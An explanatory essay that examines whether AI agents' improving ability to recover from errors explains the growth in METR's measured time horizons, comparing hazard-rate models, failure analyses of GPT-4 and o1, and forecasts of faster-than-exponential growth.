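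A reliable check can make a model much more likely to complete a long deduction. Suppose a proof consists of ten lemmas, and a model has an even chance of proving each one on each attempt. Without a checker, it gets the whole proof right about once in a thousand attempts. If Lean checks every lemma and the model can try each up to ten times, it succeeds 99% of the time. The model is no more accurate than before, but Lean catches each error before the model moves on to the next lemma. Real proofs benefit less because the model fails to prove some lemmas on every attempt, as happened with the hardest moves in Checkers Jumping.

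Formal mathematics has the strictest checks available, but a mistranslated problem can still pass them unnoticed. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. *IndiMathBench* (2025), which had models translate 312 problems into Lean, notes that passing Lean's check is necessary but not sufficient for a correct translation. In one collection that Lin, Tang and colleagues examined, people judged over 80% of a sample of unsolved problems to be mistranslated.

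The relevant distinction is therefore between checked and unchecked work, and it is a matter of degree. A model that rereads its own reasoning has a weak check, which catches some errors along the way but rarely changes a finished answer. Voting and looking ahead are stronger checks but can miss errors that the model makes consistently. If recovery makes horizons diverge, they should diverge between tasks where a wrong step is easy to detect and tasks where it isn't, and both kinds exist in deduction and in agents' work.

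## What measured time horizons show about recovery

If error recovery drives the growth of time horizons, METR's data should show signs of it. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 1106 (a November 2023 version of GPT-4) and 32 by o1 (a late-2024 reasoning model) and sorted them by cause of failure.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 1106 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
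| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

If both models were equally prone to repeating failed actions, a drop as large as the one from 12 to 2 would occur by chance in only about 1 in 400 comparisons. Kwa and colleagues interpreted the drop as a sign that newer models adapt to their mistakes much better.

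By a rough calculation, ending GPT-4's repetition would explain about a third of the growth in time horizon from GPT-4 1106 to o1, counted in doublings. Curves that the researcher Jacob Hilton fitted with METR's code imply horizons of about 9 minutes for GPT-4 1106 and 39 minutes for o1, a 4.5-fold increase. If all 12 of GPT-4's repetitive runs had succeeded instead, its hazard rate would have fallen by 39% and its horizon would have been about 1.6 times as long. This estimate is too high, because some of those runs would have failed for another reason.

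Early abandonment rose as a share of failures partly because repetition had nearly vanished and the shares have to add up to 100%. Among the failures that did not involve repetition, abandonment rose only from 42% to 53%. But an agent that gives up after an error has not recovered from it either, so abandonment may have replaced repetition as a way of failing to recover. Together, the two account for 65% of GPT-4's failures and 56% of o1's, a much smaller improvement than the fall in repetition alone.

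The two sets of failures also come from different tasks. Kwa and colleagues point out that o1 succeeded more often, so the tasks it failed were harder. Both models are now very old. Later studies use other categories and don't extend the comparison.

Faster improvement on tasks with good feedback would be another possible sign of error recovery. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to look for information. They scored their longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors, including limited resources and a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their success rates improved at a similar pace on messy and clean tasks. If recovery from clear feedback were the main source of growth, success rates should have risen faster on the clean tasks. The similar pace is only weak evidence against that explanation,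 because most of the 16 factors have little to do with feedback.

METR's November 2026 results seem to suggest the opposite. They show continued exponential progress on tasks that a program can check and weaker results on tasks that need judgment. In one judgment task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer. Better training on checkable tasks would produce the same gap even if agents never corrected an error during a run.

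### Hazard rates that fall with task length

Success rates at different task lengths offer a more mathematical test. Hamilton (2026) replaced Ord's constant-hazard model with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis that lets the hazard rate change as a task gets longer. In terms of the time horizon h, the curve is

chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

where t is the task's length in human working time and κ is the shape parameter. If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and this is Ord's original formula. Above 1, the hazard rises with length, as it does for a machine part that wears out. Below 1, it falls, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. The overall level of the hazard is a separate matter, which Hamilton's version of the formula expresses with a parameter called λ.

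Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model tested, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. κ was about 0.37 for the people who attempted METR's tasks. The table shows what these values mean for agents or people with the same 50% horizon.

| κ | Change in hazard rate when length doubles | Success at a quarter of the horizon | Success at 4 times the horizon | Success at 10 times the horizon |
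|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | none | 84% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (typical of AI models) | −24% | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.37 (people) | −35% | 66% | 31% | 20% |

A lower κ means more successes on very long tasks but more failures on short ones. It also explains the size of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, which the constant-hazard model got wrong. With κ between about 0.63 and 0.82, which is within Hamilton's range, the Weibull curve gives the four- to six-fold gap that METR measured.

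Hamilton interprets the results to mean that agents overcome problems as they go, rather than accumulating errors until they fail. People's lower κ would then mean that they correct errors better. Hamilton compares this to Peto's paradox in biology. Whales have far more cells than people and live longer, yet they don't get cancer correspondingly more often, probably because their bodies suppress and repair damage better.

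The analysis changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

Hamilton was more cautious about the curve. METR's logistic curve fitted better for seven models and the Weibull curve for another seven, and a combined analysis slightly favoured METR's. The two curves are almost the same in the middle of the data but differ greatly at the ends. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic, and the data can't show which is right.

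The Weibull model can't be taken literally for very short tasks. With κ at 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, it implies that people are 99% reliable only on tasks that take less than about 0.06 seconds.

### Progress in the level of the hazard, not its shape

Hamilton found no link between κ and a model's size or capability. Better models had a lower hazard at every task length, but their hazard fell with length in much the same way as that of weaker models. Ord also found that κ values clustered around 0.6, with little change over the years. After METR released new data, Hamilton added that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had reached roughly the human level on λ, but humans still had a lower κ.

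Fithian supports this with a different method. METR's standard analysis lets the steepness of the success curve vary from model to model. A version that uses the same steepness for every model better predicted results on unseen tasks by 11 of 12 measures, so most of the apparent differences in steepness between models are probably noise.

If a falling hazard rate is the sign of error correction, as Hamilton suggests, then agents' error correction has barely improved while their horizons have grown enormously. That seems to count against the view that recovery drives the growth.

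But a hazard that falls during a task is a poor sign of error correction. In the recovery formula, the hazard at every step is e × (1 − r), where e is the error rate and r is the recovery rate. Because this is constant, κ would be 1 whether the agent repaired none of its errors or 95% of them. Raising r lowers the hazard at every step, which is the kind of progress that Hamilton and Ord found. κ would fall below 1 only if recovery improved during a task, for instance because the agent became familiar with the project. In the business workflow tests described earlier, agents instead recovered less often on longer tasks.

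Failed runs by GPT-4 1106 and o1 suggest that o1 was much less likely to repeat a failed action. This difference did not visibly affect the steepness of their success curves, which was almost identical in Hilton's fits, at 0.78 for GPT-4 1106 and 0.74 for o1.

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

The mix of easy and hard tasks, which Ord mentioned in a footnote, is another, simpler explanation for the falling hazard. METR's data don't show when a run went wrong, so the "hazard in the third hour" comes from comparing tasks that take people two hours with different tasks that take three, rather than from observing an agent's risk of failure fall as it worked.

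Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with 0.1 failures per hour, and half are hard, with 1 failure per hour. Each rate is constant, and the agent never repairs anything. At the start, the average hazard is 0.55 per hour. By two hours, the agent has survived 82% of the easy tasks but only 14% of the hard ones, so easy tasks make up 86% of the survivors. The average hazard among them is

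0.86 × 0.1 + 0.14 × 1 ≈ 0.23 per hour

The measured hazard has fallen by more than half, although the agent is no safer on any task than it was at the start.

METR's tasks do seem to vary like this, since GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on many tasks near its horizon. Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When a system attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. The figure would have been only about 60% if each attempt had succeeded independently at the rate predicted from the task's length. Length therefore leaves out a lot of what makes a task hard for a given system.

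Agents may still be recovering from errors. Some tasks may be easy because they give clear error messages, so the agent fixes its mistakes every time. But the success curve would look the same if the agent made no mistakes on those tasks.

The way difficulty rises with length can have a similar effect. Fithian's difficulty estimates are nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so success hardly falls over that range and a fitted curve will show a low hazard there. That low hazard comes from METR's selection of tasks rather than from agents becoming more careful.

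Hilton's alternative to the constant-hazard model also produces a falling hazard without any recovery. The idea is that a longer task is more likely to contain one especially hard part, and the agent succeeds if it can manage the hardest part. In a simple version, the task and the agent each draw random numbers. A longer task draws more numbers, a more capable agent also draws more, and whoever has the single highest number wins. The chance of success is then

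chance of success = h / (h + t)

An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 20% of four-hour tasks, the same as under a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. Its hazard would fall from 1 per hour on the shortest tasks to 0.5 at one hour and 0.25 at three hours.

This model predicts a steepness of 1 on METR's curve. Hilton's fits gave between 0.71 and 1.13 for the AI models and 0.56 for people. Errors in the measured human task times flatten the curve, which could explain why most values are below 1. Hilton doesn't regard either model as complete. The constant-hazard model leaves out recovery from small errors, and the hardest-part model leaves out failures on the easier parts.

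The comparison with people also has problems. Ord noted that it mixes people of different abilities, and ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks. This would keep human success rates high on long tasks even if nobody corrected any errors, and METR's public data are not enough to test it. People may well be better than agents at correcting their mistakes, but a κ of 0.37 is not good evidence for it.

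The recent change from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 might be an exception to the stable shape. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimates, in which the 50% horizon rose from about 4.9 hours to 12.0 but the 80% horizon rose only from 49 minutes to 70. On a Weibull curve, this would mean κ fell from about 0.63 to 0.49, toward the human value. One would expect such a fall if Opus 4.6 had improved mainly at completing long tasks.

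It is too early to read much into this. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is very wide and overlaps with the one for Opus 4.5. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the recent data, describes the split between the 50% and 80% horizons as strange because they had previously moved together, and repeats a suggestion that noise has inflated the latest 50% figures. Ord had made a similar guess about Opus 4.5, which had a long 50% horizon and an unremarkable 80% one. He was sure its κ would be closer to the human value, and was puzzled when it wasn't.

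### An estimate for two Claude models

Since the success curve can't separate recovery from accuracy, the alternative is to take recovery rates measured elsewhere and ask how much growth they would predict. Two of the models in ReInBench, the set of annotated desktop runs, also have METR time horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. If nothing else had changed, the recovery formula would give

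(1 − 0.456) / (1 − 0.659) ≈ 1.6

so the newer model's horizon would be about 1.6 times as long. On the first version of METR's tasks, the horizon was 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 1 hour 53 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 1.9 times as long. That is close to the single doubling that the long-run trend predicts for the seven months between their releases. Taken at face value, better recovery would account for about 70% of the growth, counted in doublings.

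The face-value estimate of recovery's contribution is probably too high, because Sonnet 4.5 also made only about half as many errors per run. Better recovery and fewer errors would together triple the horizon, which is more than METR measured, so the desktop results can't carry over unchanged to METR's tasks. If only the relative sizes of the two improvements carried over, recovery would account for about 40% of the growth and accuracy for 60%.

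Even this range, from 40% to 70%, depends on several doubtful assumptions. Agents' horizons are far shorter on desktop tasks than on software tasks. The formula treats every unrepaired error as fatal, which was not true of the desktop runs. The two models also made different errors, and the newer model's may have been easier or harder to repair.

METR's side of the comparison is uncertain too. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks in the original suite take people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving. Using a single version of the suite at least avoids confusing changes in the test with progress by the models. When METR moved to the next version, it changed both the tasks and the software that runs them, and re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models.

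The estimate shows that recovery could plausibly have contributed a large part of one doubling, but it provides little evidence about the next one. For recovery alone to multiply the horizon by 1.6 again, the recovery rate would have to rise from 65.9% to about 79%.

### Whether growth is already faster than exponential

A recovery rate that keeps improving could eventually show up as acceleration, with each doubling of the horizon taking less time than the one before. When METR published its first results in March 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors of the *AI 2027* forecast, argued that the trend should do this, and suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the last. The difference from ordinary exponential growth is dramatic. If the first doubling takes seven months, the next takes 6.3, the one after that 5.7, and so on. All the doublings together, however many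 there are, take

7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

so the horizon would become infinite in under six years.

METR compared several curves fitted to the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Growth has since sped up to tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, whereas a seven-month doubling time would give only about 3.3-fold.

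However, growth can move to a faster exponential without continuing to accelerate, and there are other explanations for the change. Hilton attributed the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 to reinforcement learning, a new method that developers could scale up quickly because they had started with so little computing power. That effect should fade once reinforcement learning uses as much computing power as the rest of training. A more recent cause is AI's contribution to AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's study of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times). More than half of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research, which would speed up progress in both accuracy and recovery.

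The choice of statistical method also matters. The error that METR corrected in March 2026 had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones, and an error of that kind makes a trend appear to accelerate.

Mathematics may offer the strongest evidence of faster-than-exponential growth. Hilton, who had been sceptical, reopened the question in 2026 after a remark by Noam Brown of OpenAI. Brown had noticed that the time mathematicians needed for problems AI could solve was growing about tenfold each year, from five seconds for school arithmetic to about 100 minutes for a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. On that trend, the next step would have been about 15 hours. Instead, AI solved problems like those on the Millennium Prize list, which had occupied mathematicians for decades.

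If that jump is real, horizons have grown faster in a field built on deduction than in software, where agents get constant feedback. This would be hard to reconcile with the idea that feedback gives agents a special advantage, although systems that search for proofs can also check their work and make many attempts. Hilton lists several reasons for caution: people announce the problems AI solves but not all the ones it fails to solve, the systems use very different amounts of computing, and it is unclear whose working time should count as the human time for a famous open problem. An index of mathematical ability from the research group Epoch AI shows no matching acceleration.

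### Whether horizons must eventually become infinite

Kokotajlo's main argument, which doesn't depend on the data, is that later doublings of the time horizon should come more quickly if AI learns skills at a steady rate. Long tasks need skills that short ones don't, but the number of these skills is limited, and most of them already matter in tasks much shorter than ten years. It would be strange if an AI that almost always completes tasks that take a professional ten years failed at tasks that take 160 years, and needed four more doublings, and perhaps two more years of development, to manage them.

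Error correction is an obvious candidate for one of these skills. In a reply to Hilton, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters said that error correction, planning and tracking down subtle bugs separate a ten-hour programming task from a one-hour task. By contrast, going from million-year tasks to ten-million-year tasks would seem to need no new skill of this kind.

Suppose the error rate stays fixed while the recovery rate rises from 50% by ten percentage points a year. Under the recovery formula, the horizon grows by 25% in the first year, 33% in the second, 50% in the third and 100% in the fourth. In the fifth year, recovery reaches 100% and the horizon becomes infinite. Steady progress in recovery would thus produce faster-than-exponential growth, but only if it continued until recovery was perfect.

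Hilton objects that nothing complex is perfect, so the horizon would remain finite. If an AI completed 99% of tasks that take a million years, it would complete a task made up of 69 of these in a row half the time, giving it a horizon of 69 million years. Hilton also gives a reason to expect the horizon to keep growing exponentially. A task twice as long gives a model feedback half as often during training, so doubling the horizon should take about twice the computing power, and computing power has been growing exponentially.

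The forecaster conceded that this was the main argument against an infinite horizon, but still found it odd to imagine a superintelligence that almost always fails at tasks beyond some length. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) accepts that there is a good argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential, but says there is little data on how strong the effect would be. Forecasts depend heavily on its strength. In one version of the *AI 2027* group's model, making each doubling as hard as the last, instead of 8% easier, moved the predicted arrival of superintelligence from 2034 to after 2045.

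Part of the disagreement is about definitions. METR measures the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to 50%, but people also fail at long tasks. One could instead measure the length up to which an AI does better than people. In Hilton's fits, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beats METR's human testers on tasks of up to about 34 minutes, and o1 does so only up to about 2 minutes. This kind of horizon can be infinite even for an AI that makes mistakes, because if its success rate starts higher than people's and falls no faster, it stays ahead at every length. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for this measure. The number in its title, about 840,000 years, mostly shows how sensitive the measure is. When the two success curves are nearly parallel, a tiny change in steepness greatly shifts the point where they cross, and here that point is far beyond METR's longest tasks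 at the time, which took about 30 hours.

On METR's definition, errors that nobody can repair keep the horizon finite, because they keep the recovery rate below 100%. In the example of steady progress, a limit of 95% would stop the acceleration in the fifth year, just before the horizon would have become infinite. After that, the horizon could grow only as fast as the agent reduced the number of irreparable errors. It might still grow exponentially for a long time, but no longer because the agent was getting better at repairs.
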